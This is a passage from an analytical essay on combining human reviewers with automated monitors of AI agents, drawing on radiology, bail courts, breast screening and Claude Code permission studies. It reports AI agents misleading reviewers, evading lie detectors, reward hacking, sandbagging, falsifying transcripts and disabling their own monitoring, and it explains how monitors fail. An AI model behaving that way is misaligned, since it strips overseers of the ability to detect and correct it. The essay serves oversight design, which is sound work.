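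Experience seems to protect people better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without it. This is weak evidence at most, because each group had only three readers.

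Forming an opinion first may not be enough protection either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before forming an opinion. When they saw it afterwards, they still made biased revisions in 34%. Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut both figures to about 17%. This resembles the fact-checking experiments, where showing people evidence worked better than showing verdicts. Because AI advice can bias revisions, a developer who wants a reviewer's unassisted opinion should record it and keep it even if the reviewer later changes their mind.

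Differences in the setups could explain why Agarwal's radiologists gave the AI too little weight and Dratsch's gave it too much. Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and each suggestion was a category, which is easy to copy. Agarwal's radiologists received a probability and had to decide what to do with it. Monitors often produce both a score and a verdict, so their developers should expect either mistake from reviewers.

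### Judges who overrule a risk score

Laboratory readers have little at stake, but American bail judges decide whether defendants go home or wait for trial in jail. In many places, judges first see a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The score comes with a recommendation, which the judge can override.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. A judge who releases more people will see more misconduct, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

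Some of those 70% were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released the kinds of defendants that strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues could use the lenient judges' results, with some extrapolation, to estimate the missing outcomes.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

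This successful minority resembled the other judges in experience, politics and demographics, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the score about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. To see how they differed, Angelova and colleagues predicted judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm, a method much like judgmental bootstrapping. The good judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. In lens-model terms, the good judges had a positive C because they knew something useful that was not in the file.

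A survey of the judges suggests why some were more accurate than others. The more accurate judges said they paid more attention to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more emphasis on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable benefit. A reviewer who has just read about a dramatic act of sabotage might be similarly harsh on the next few runs.

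So a developer can't use seniority to identify its good overriders and has to track how each reviewer's overrides turn out. It has the same missing-data problem as the court, because usually nobody investigates a flagged run further after a reviewer clears it. Assigning flagged cases to reviewers at random would help, as it did in the bail study. But if five reviewers each read 100 flagged cases a week and 1.9% of those are real, each reviewer sees about two real cases a week, and the developer would still need months of follow-up to tell a good overrider from a lucky one.

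### Rare targets

Those two cases a week also pose a problem for the reviewer's attention. When people rarely find what they are looking for, they stop looking sooner and miss more of it. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a target object. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

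A reviewer who sees only flagged cases, where 1.9% are real, is close to the second condition. For a reviewer of the unfiltered stream, where 0.1% are real, real cases would be much rarer than in that condition. Better filtering should therefore make reviewers more attentive as well as save them time. In the earlier example, adding a second monitor with independent errors raised the share of real cases among the flags to 28%.

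The best evidence from AI output comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its user's permission by default before running many commands. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside firm hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once per session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that approves or blocks actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

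People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the software let through, about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15%. Blocking a command whenever either of them objected would have raised the catch rate from the software's 89.0% to 89.6%. Requiring both to object, as happens when a person can approve anything the software flags, would have lowered it to 13%. Real users would surely be more careful with a command that carried a warning, but they would have to be far more careful to make up the difference.

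Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The rarity of dangerous commands, boredom and tiredness could all contribute to the drop, and testers who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers were also working on someone else's code, with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was about to make the automated check the default. Even so, people who knew someone was evaluating them approved six out of seven plainly dangerous commands.

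### Approving an agent's actions

Real users approve nearly all permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%, and the August 2026 announcement reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself mean that people are careless, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%.

Other figures suggest that many users have stopped reading permission requests. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Yet when Claude Code presented a plan for the whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time. A plan is worth reading because it affects whether users get what they want, and it comes up far less often than a request to run one command. Plans may also deserve rejection more often than single commands do.

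Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this will get worse. The person approving an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the job done, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can check them. Users therefore approve by habit. Because the agent now does the work, they also lose practice at it and become less able to recognize mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system does more by itself.

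Their remedies include having people write down their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating reviewers, and planting known errors to see who catches them. They also want a reviewer who doesn't benefit from the approval.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while following a plan with many steps. That's a fair reply, but one half of their argument is better supported than the other. Anthropic's experiment is strong evidence that people stop paying attention within a single session. The evidence that overseeing agents reduces skill over months or years is much weaker, and relies largely on users' own accounts and on studies of other uses of AI, such as writing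 essays.

Professional reviewers who read transcripts afterwards are also in a better position than these users. Their job is to look for misbehavior, and they are not waiting for the agent to finish a task for them. Their catch rate is probably higher than 13.6%, though the rarity of real cases affects them too.

### Reasons to let a person decide

The first argument for giving a human the final word is often that people know things the monitor doesn't, and so judge more accurately. The evidence partly supports this. Clinical history improved the radiologists' readings, and the best judges made good use of facts that were not in the risk score. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated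 it as approved by the user, who would have known it wasn't.

People's knowledge of the context is a reason to ask them, but it doesn't follow that they should make the whole decision. A developer could ask the user, "Did you want the agent to delete these files?" and have a rule use the answer in making the decision. It's also harder to answer that question by reflex than to approve a line of code that way.

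The second reason to give the reviewer the final word is also about accuracy. A monitor may fail on new kinds of misbehavior that it wasn't built to detect, and a person may notice a rare fact that settles the matter. But people can fail on unfamiliar cases too. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested people with AI help on examples unlike the AI's training data. On three difficult tasks, they did no better than the AI alone. The study is old and used weaker systems, but nobody has shown that transcript reviewers are good at recognizing misbehavior they have never seen before.

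Another reason to give the reviewer the final word is responsibility. When an agent leaks a customer's data, someone should have to answer for it, and software can't. Some laws also require human oversight. Neither reason makes the verdicts more accurate. Dratsch has suggested that radiologists who feel accountable may be less prone to automation bias, but evidence from bail courts offers little support for this.

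RSNA, the radiology society that reported his suggestion, gives no measurement of the effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote.

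A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges would face for their decisions, presumably because a judge who follows the algorithm is easier to defend if things go wrong. A reviewer who clears a run that the monitor also cleared has the same defense. Making one person answer for the monitor's thresholds and its overall results might be fairer than blaming whoever approved the 51st request of the day.

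A reviewer who is usually less accurate than the monitor may still be worth having, because someone has to be able to shut an agent down if the monitor fails on many cases at once. This could happen, for instance, if the agent finds a way to fool the monitor.

People can have the final word without approving every action. Claude Code's automated check hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI's similar system for Codex interrupts users rarely enough that they can reasonably think about each decision.

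## What is lost when human ratings feed the monitor

Reviewers who see a flag before they decide often follow it, even when it is wrong. A developer can prevent this by collecting blind ratings, which reviewers record before they see the monitor's verdict, and combining them with the monitor's score by formula. The formula may also be more accurate than people who combine the two in their heads, as it was for the radiologists. But human review then becomes less useful as a check on the monitor.

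### Three meanings of independence

People who want human review to be "independent" may want reviewers whose errors don't coincide with the monitor's, so that one catches what the other misses. Or they may want blind ratings, or reviewers with the authority to raise an alarm or stop an agent whatever the monitor's score is.

A developer can have one kind of independence without the others. A reviewer who rates blind can still make the same mistakes as the monitor if both read the same misleading transcript. A safety officer can have full authority to shut an agent down but use it only when the monitor raises an alarm. The table shows how three common uses of ratings affect each kind.

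| What the developer does | Errors that differ from the monitor's | Blind ratings | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds blind ratings to a combined score | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Trains the monitor on past ratings | Weakened | Kept | Kept, if reviewers can still raise alarms |
| Shows reviewers the flag and lets them decide | Weakened | Lost | Kept |

Pooling ratings with the monitor's output takes away only a reviewer's power to trigger an alarm alone. In the earlier example with independent errors, a case that only the reviewer flagged had a 0.25% chance of being real misbehavior. If the alarm requires a 1% chance, that reviewer can never set it off alone. The other losses arise because developers then tend to test the score against the same reviewers, retrain the monitor on the ratings, or train an AI system to get a good score.

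### Testing a score against its own inputs

Testing a combined score against human ratings is circular if those ratings are already part of the score. Human judgment is otherwise the obvious standard for the test, and it supplied the labels for MALT and many other test sets.

Take the extreme case of a monitor that produces random numbers. The combined score is the plain average of the monitor's number and the reviewer's rating, which vary equally widely and have nothing to do with each other. The correlation between this average and the rating is

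1 ÷ √2 = 0.71

A developer who treated the ratings as the truth would conclude that the combined score works well. Suppose, however, that the ratings correlate with the truth at 0.44, the average in the lens-model studies for people without practice. The combined score then correlates with the truth at only 0.44 × 0.71 = 0.31. Adding the monitor has made the verdicts less accurate than the ratings alone, but the developer would not see this by testing the score against those same ratings.

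Testing on new cases doesn't help if the reviewers' ratings of those cases also go into the score. It does solve a separate problem, that fitted weights partly follow chance patterns in the data. If a developer fitted a regression to 500 ratings using 25 cues unrelated to them, its predictions would still correlate with those ratings at about 0.22, but the correlation on new cases would be about zero.

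A rating can therefore be used to help produce a case's score or to test that score, but not both. This matters for the company with 500 ratings a week, because each rating it holds back for testing is one it can't use to improve a verdict.

The same thing happens when a language model's answers serve as the ground truth. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models as judges, treating each judge's answers to multiple-choice questions as correct when grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

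### Inherited blind spots

A developer who tests the score only on held-out ratings can still miss its errors, because the reviewers who label the test cases may have the same blind spots as those who labeled the training cases.

When a monitor is trained on reviewers' ratings, its agreement with those reviewers is mostly evidence that the training worked. Suppose that 20 of 100 bad runs use a trick that no reviewer recognizes, so reviewers label all 20 harmless. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat such runs as harmless. Tested against fresh labels from the same reviewers, it catches all 80 runs labeled bad, for an apparent true positive rate of 100%, but its real rate is 80%. A better monitor that caught all 100 would score worse, because 20 of its catches would count as false alarms.

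Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than it appears, even if nobody trained it on these reviewers' labels. Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
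| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern in 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They warn that people may defer more to AI oversight just as the models' blind spots become more alike.

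Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges favor models that resemble them. In one example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Keeping a model from grading its own answers is therefore not enough to make the grading fair.

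Two 2026 papers also found that models share wrong answers. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that OpenAI and Anthropic models shared some of the wrong answers they were most confident in. Its evidence is weak because it comes from only 46 questions and at least one comparison was not statistically significant.

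These studies probably overstate the problem for monitoring in one respect. Many multiple-choice questions have one tempting wrong answer, and some have a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be counted as making the same error, which could also explain part of why more accurate models' errors agree more often. On the other hand, when two monitors both give a wrong yes-or-no verdict on the same case, they always agree.

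People seem to differ from one another more than models do. Kohli calculated that nine language models were together worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes on three language tests, while human annotators were together worth between 4.0 and 5.8.

People's errors also differ from models' errors, and in the October 2026 routing study the two correlated at only 0.41. Training the monitor on human ratings may reduce this difference. If it raised the correlation between monitor and reviewer from 0.41 to 0.80, for instance, the pair would be equivalent to 1.11 independent judges instead of 1.42, by the formula given earlier. The monitor might be more accurate, but a reviewer's agreement with it would add very little evidence.

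### Training an AI system against the score

Developers also use monitoring scores to train the AI system under review, rewarding outputs that score well and penalizing those that look like misbehavior. The system can then improve its score by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the score doesn't detect. If the score includes a human rating, training also rewards whatever persuades the reviewer.

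Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training for human approval has this effect. They had people judge a model's answers before and after such training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved more of them. On questions the model got wrong both times, approval of its answers rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. Wen and colleagues call these approvals false positives, though for a reviewer looking for misbehavior they would be misses.

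The size of this effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, examined the code and found that the model was usually given too little of each story to answer the question. The software that scored its answers during training was given none of the story, so it could reward arguments for being convincing but not for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and also switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

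The critics didn't repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But their criticism makes the 24 points a poor guide to what happens in a well-built training run. It also suggests that the risk of misleading answers is greatest when a system can't find the right answer or can't get credit for it, because it then has more to gain from being persuasive.

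Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested something closer to a combined score by adding a lie detector to simulated human labeling and training models on the resulting labels. Depending on the setup, the models either became mostly honest, with deception rates below 25%, or learned to lie in ways the detector missed, with rates above 85%. A detector that caught more lies made honesty more likely. Training against a monitor can therefore work, but a developer can't assume that fewer flags mean better behavior.

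*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would hold up during training, which is a warning for developers who choose monitors by their initial accuracy. The study compared real monitors with artificial ones whose errors were random, which gave the model no pattern to learn. The artificial monitors prevented reward hacking as well as the real ones or better, even when they were less accurate at the start.

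Wong and colleagues also tested whether other monitors could still catch what the monitor used in training now missed. In three of their training runs, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three other language models that were not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have reduced the loss, and they trained the same small model in all of their experiments.

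That study did not test whether human reviewers were fooled too. If reviewers can be fooled, training against a combined score would make even those whose ratings never entered it less able to catch misbehavior, because the system would have learned to misbehave in ways that look harmless to people in general. Blind rating would not prevent this, because the transcript itself would look harmless.

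This argument is much weaker for a score that a developer uses only to watch a system. But the two uses are easy to mix. A developer who changes a model's training until the number of flags goes down, and then releases the version with the fewest, is also selecting for a good score, just more slowly.

### Skill and attention

Human review is also a less useful check if the reviewers get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that may turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. The study compared only procedures done without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier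 procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

The drop of six percentage points has a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomized, and according to the review, different patients, the season or a trend over time could each have contributed.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimeters.

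| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues think the difference in design may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using the AI in their other procedures when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If so, the loss may be a temporary habit of looking less carefully, which fades once the AI is gone. Pedersen and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when the AI was on.

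The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error for experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. So the trial is good evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill, but weak evidence against a modest one.

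Even a temporary loss of skill would matter in transcript review, because the monitor would stay on. The extent of the harm depends largely on what work the reviewers do. Those who rate whole transcripts without seeing the monitor's verdict keep practicing the full task, so pooling their ratings with the monitor's should harm their skill less than showing them the verdict would. Under confidence-based routing, reviewers practice only on cases where the monitor has low confidence, so they would seldom see an ordinary harmless run and might lose their sense of what one looks like.

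Pooling could still reduce reviewers' effort. A reviewer who knows that their rating is one of seven inputs to a formula may read the transcript less closely than one whose alarm will stop the agent. None of the studies described here measured this.

### Two alarms or one score

Engineers often protect against failure with redundancy, which means using several separate safeguards, any one of which is enough. A redundant monitoring system would let either the monitor or the reviewer raise an alarm alone.

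Suppose the monitor catches 80% of misbehavior, the reviewer catches 60%, and their errors are independent. Misbehavior goes undetected only if both miss it, which happens in 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of cases.

That figure depends on the two having no common cause of failure. A transcript that an agent has falsified could mislead the monitor and the reviewer alike. If a tenth of all bad cases defeat both, and the rates of 80% and 60% hold for the rest, the share that escapes is

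0.10 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 17.2%

The misses have more than doubled. If the developer measured the 80% and 60% on a set that already included those cases, both judges must do better than that on the other cases, and they miss 13.3% in total. In both calculations, most of the misses come from the common cause, so improving either judge on the other cases would help little.

Redundancy also adds false alarms. If the monitor and the reviewer each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, together they flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. Among 100,000 cases with 100 bad ones, catches would rise from 80 to 92 and false alarms from 4,995 to 9,740, or about 395 extra false alarms for each extra catch. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, adding the reviewer would be worthwhile only if the reviewer wrongly flagged no more than about 1.25% of the harmless cases the monitor passed. As with pooling, the company could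 do this only for the few hundred cases a week that people rate.

A fair comparison with pooling holds the false positive rate fixed. Suppose the monitor and the reviewer both give graded scores that follow normal distributions with the same spread. At a false positive rate of 5%, a detection rate of 80% means that the monitor's average score for bad cases is 2.49 standard deviations above its average for harmless ones. For the reviewer, the gap is 1.90. The best weighted sum of two independent scores has a gap of

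√(2.49² + 1.90²) = 3.13

which gives a detection rate of 93% at the same 5%. To keep the total at 5% when either can raise an alarm, each must have a stricter threshold, with a false positive rate of about 2.5%. The monitor then catches 70% and the reviewer 48%, so together they catch 84%.

| Rule, at 5% false positives | Ordinary misbehavior | Misbehavior that looks harmless to the monitor |
|---|---|---|
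| Monitor alone | 80% | 5% |
| Combined score | 93% | 31% |
| Either can raise an alarm | 84% | 49% |

A combined score does better than separate alarms as long as the reviewer and the monitor both work as expected. In the last column, the monitor scores bad runs the same as harmless ones, and separate alarms do better. The combined score still gives most of its weight to the monitor, while the reviewer's own alarm is unaffected. If the monitor is confidently wrong and scores bad runs two standard deviations below the harmless average, the combined score catches almost nothing, while the separate alarms still catch 48%. The monitor was confidently wrong about the run with the doctored clock, which it scored 0.

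By these figures, pooling catches more misbehavior overall unless the monitor scores about a third of it as harmless. That is a high share for everyday reward hacking, which monitors detect well. It is more plausible for skilled sandbagging, or for a system that developers have trained against the monitor. The monitor might also not be running. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened their own monitoring in two incidents (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

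### Who answers for the verdict

A reviewer with authority can explain a decision and take the blame for it. When a formula determines the outcome, each reviewer contributes only a number. If a run that leaks customer data passes, a reviewer who flagged it with a 9 was right but had no power to stop it, and one who gave it a 3 can point out that a different rating would not have changed the score. Critics of pooling can reasonably object that nobody made the decision.

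Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

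A rating that is only an input to a formula would probably not satisfy these requirements, because the person who gives it can't reverse the result. However, Article 14 seldom applies to the monitoring described here, because it covers only high-risk systems. Most of these are systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. The list would cover an agent that screens job applicants but not most coding agents.

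It also doesn't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date and says some other high-risk rules will wait until 2028. The law firm Cooley says the main reason for the delay is that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance aren't ready.

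Defenders of a fixed rule can reply that it is easier to audit than a person's private judgment. A developer can publish the weights, rerun old cases, and calculate how a verdict would have changed if the reviewer had given a 9 instead of a 3. Nobody can do that with a reviewer's reasoning, and reviewers may know their own rules as poorly as the rheumatologists did. Whoever chose the weights and threshold can also answer for those choices, with a record of every case the rule decided.

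This is a good reply about how the ratings and the monitor's score are combined, but it doesn't apply to the score itself, which may come from a language model whose reasons are as hard to inspect as a person's. Someone also still needs to be able to stop an agent while it is doing damage that the rule has failed to detect.

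## How to keep a separate human check

A developer can include human ratings in a combined score and still have a human check on the monitor if it keeps some of the human judgments separate. Hospitals have tried for decades to keep second opinions separate, and their experience shows how easily a second opinion becomes a copy of the first.

### Blind ratings

Review software can keep ratings blind by locking each rating before it shows the monitor's score and storing any later change separately. But if reviewers receive only flagged cases, they can infer the monitor's verdict without seeing its score, so the developer should mix in unflagged cases.

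English breast screening offers the largest test of blinding. Two readers examine each mammogram, and at some centers the second can see the first one's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two arrangements in 1,119,191 women. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for more tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second called the woman back about 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers who could see the first decision seem to have sometimes copied it when it was to call the woman back, but not when it was that nothing was wrong.

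Cancer was present in 22.1% of the women called back under blind reading and 20.6% under open reading, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found. Blinding may not account for all of the improvement, because first readers also called back slightly fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though they had no earlier decision to copy under either arrangement. The centers that used blind reading may have had better readers or different patients.

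Blinding is also hard to maintain. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched nurses in a children's hospital give 3,563 doses that required a second nurse's check. Only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. These checks had no detectable benefit over a single nurse's check, and they took 6.4 minutes on average. There were too few independent checks to tell whether they would have worked better. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, also found too little evidence to say that double-checking reduces errors, and few of the studies distinguished independent checks from non-independent ones.

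The nurses had understandable reasons. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes wards short of staff and time, where some nurses thought a full second check of a familiar drug was unnecessary. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A reviewer who has just cleared forty similar transcripts may feel the same way about the next one.

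Software can enforce blinding better than a ward policy can, if the developer designs it to. Reporting systems in British breast screening let second readers unblind themselves, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. A developer should remove that option, or at least record each use.

The main drawback of blind review is that it takes longer, because the reviewer can't go straight to the lines the monitor flagged. Showing those lines without the verdict would help, as it did in the first fact-checking experiments, but reviewers could still guess from the selection what the monitor found. It seems reasonable to show the lines when a rating will go into a score and withhold them when the rating will be used to test that score.

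### Separate pools of reviewers

Hiding the monitor's output from reviewers keeps it from influencing their ratings, but a developer still can't test a score against ratings that went into it. The developer needs other ratings for that test, preferably from other people.

In cancer trials, two groups of people often judge the same scans. The doctors who run the trial use them to decide whether a patient's tumor has shrunk or grown. Radiologists elsewhere, who don't know which treatment the patient received, then do the same. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* found that 111 of 237 large trials (47%) used this second reading, called central review.

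Trial doctors and central reviewers can report quite different response rates. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (Dello Russo and Navarra, 2022) covers 20 mid-stage trials with 33 measured response rates. The doctors' figure was higher in 26 of the 33, with 17.5% more responses on average. Most of those trials had no comparison treatment. In larger trials that compared two treatments, the doctors tended to be too optimistic about both, so the estimated difference between treatments hardly changed.

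Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, conclude that central reviewers are often unnecessary. Lian and colleagues work for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, which would save money by dropping central reviews, but the agreement they found is good. Trial doctors' and central reviewers' readings led to the same statistical conclusion in 40 of 46 comparisons. In five of the six exceptions, only the trial doctors' readings showed a significant benefit.

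This suggests that a developer may be able to rely on the usual reviewers to compare two versions of an agent, since their leniency should affect both versions about equally. The comparison would be unreliable if training has taught one version to look good to those reviewers. A separate pool is more valuable when the developer wants to know how often an agent misbehaves, because the reviewers' leniency doesn't cancel out when only one rate is being measured.

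The second pool doesn't have to rate everything. In *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology*, Stone, Macpherson and colleagues propose that central reviewers first read a sample of patients' scans, and read the rest only if the sample shows more bias than a preset limit. Pink Sheet's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reports that advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration endorsed sample audits but said that small studies might still need a full review.

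By keeping a separate pool of reviewers as auditors, the developer gives up ratings that could have improved verdicts. The separate pool also protects less than it appears to if both pools learned from the same guide, so auditors should, if possible, have different backgrounds and sources of information from the other reviewers.

A developer also can't keep reusing the same audit ratings. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) shows a problem with using one sample of labels both to produce an estimate and to judge competing estimates. The estimate made directly from those labels can look more accurate than it is, while one that uses no labels can look less accurate than it is. After retraining a monitor on last month's audit, a developer needs new cases for the next test.

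### Alarms that only one side can cancel

Under a one-way override, a reviewer can raise an alarm whatever the monitor's score, but needs a second reviewer or a documented fact to cancel the monitor's alarm. Reviewers therefore keep authority that they would lose if their ratings were only inputs to a combined score.

Dutch breast screening used a similar rule, in which either reader could have a woman called back. Cooper and colleagues describe the results from work by Klompenhouwer and others. The arbitration figures in the table are projections, because a third reader settled the disagreements afterwards as an exercise.

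| Second reader | Who decides when the readers disagree | Cancers found | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Either reader can call back | 83.1% | 3.3% |
| Blind | Third reader | 76% | 2.2% |
| Sees first decision | Either reader can call back | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| Sees first decision | Third reader | 72.7% | 2.3% |

Letting a single reader raise an alarm increased cancer detection by about 7 percentage points when the second reader was blind to the first decision, but by only about 3 when they could see it. Developers should therefore combine one-way overrides with blind ratings. In the blind group, the override led to roughly 17 extra callbacks for each extra cancer found.

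False alarms are a drawback in monitoring too. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and reads 500 unflagged transcripts a week would raise about 25 false alarms. That is tolerable if an alarm pauses the agent until a colleague looks, but not if it stops a customer's work for a day.

Restricting who can cancel an alarm creates more work for reviewers. In a week, the monitor from the earlier example, with rates of 80% and 5%, flags 80 real cases and 4,995 harmless ones. If one reviewer, who recognizes 60% of real cases and also has a 5% false positive rate, could cancel alarms alone, 32 of the 80 real cases would be dismissed. Sending every proposed cancellation to a second reviewer with the same rates would catch 19 of those 32, assuming the two make independent errors. But it would also leave 237 more false alarms open and require 4,777 extra readings. A company that can't do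 that many could require a second reading only where a mistake would do serious damage, such as when an agent has access to customers' data.

### What a clean audit rules out

None of these arrangements helps with cases that no person reads. For those, the developer needs an audit sample of randomly chosen cases, rated by people whose ratings don't enter the score. OpenAI's audits of internal traffic serve a similar purpose.

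Suppose auditors read n random unflagged cases and find no misbehavior. If a share p of all unflagged cases were bad, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 300 cases are clean, the developer can rule out rates above 1%. After 3,000 clean cases, it can rule out rates above 1 in 1,000. (If the auditors find one bad case, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n.)

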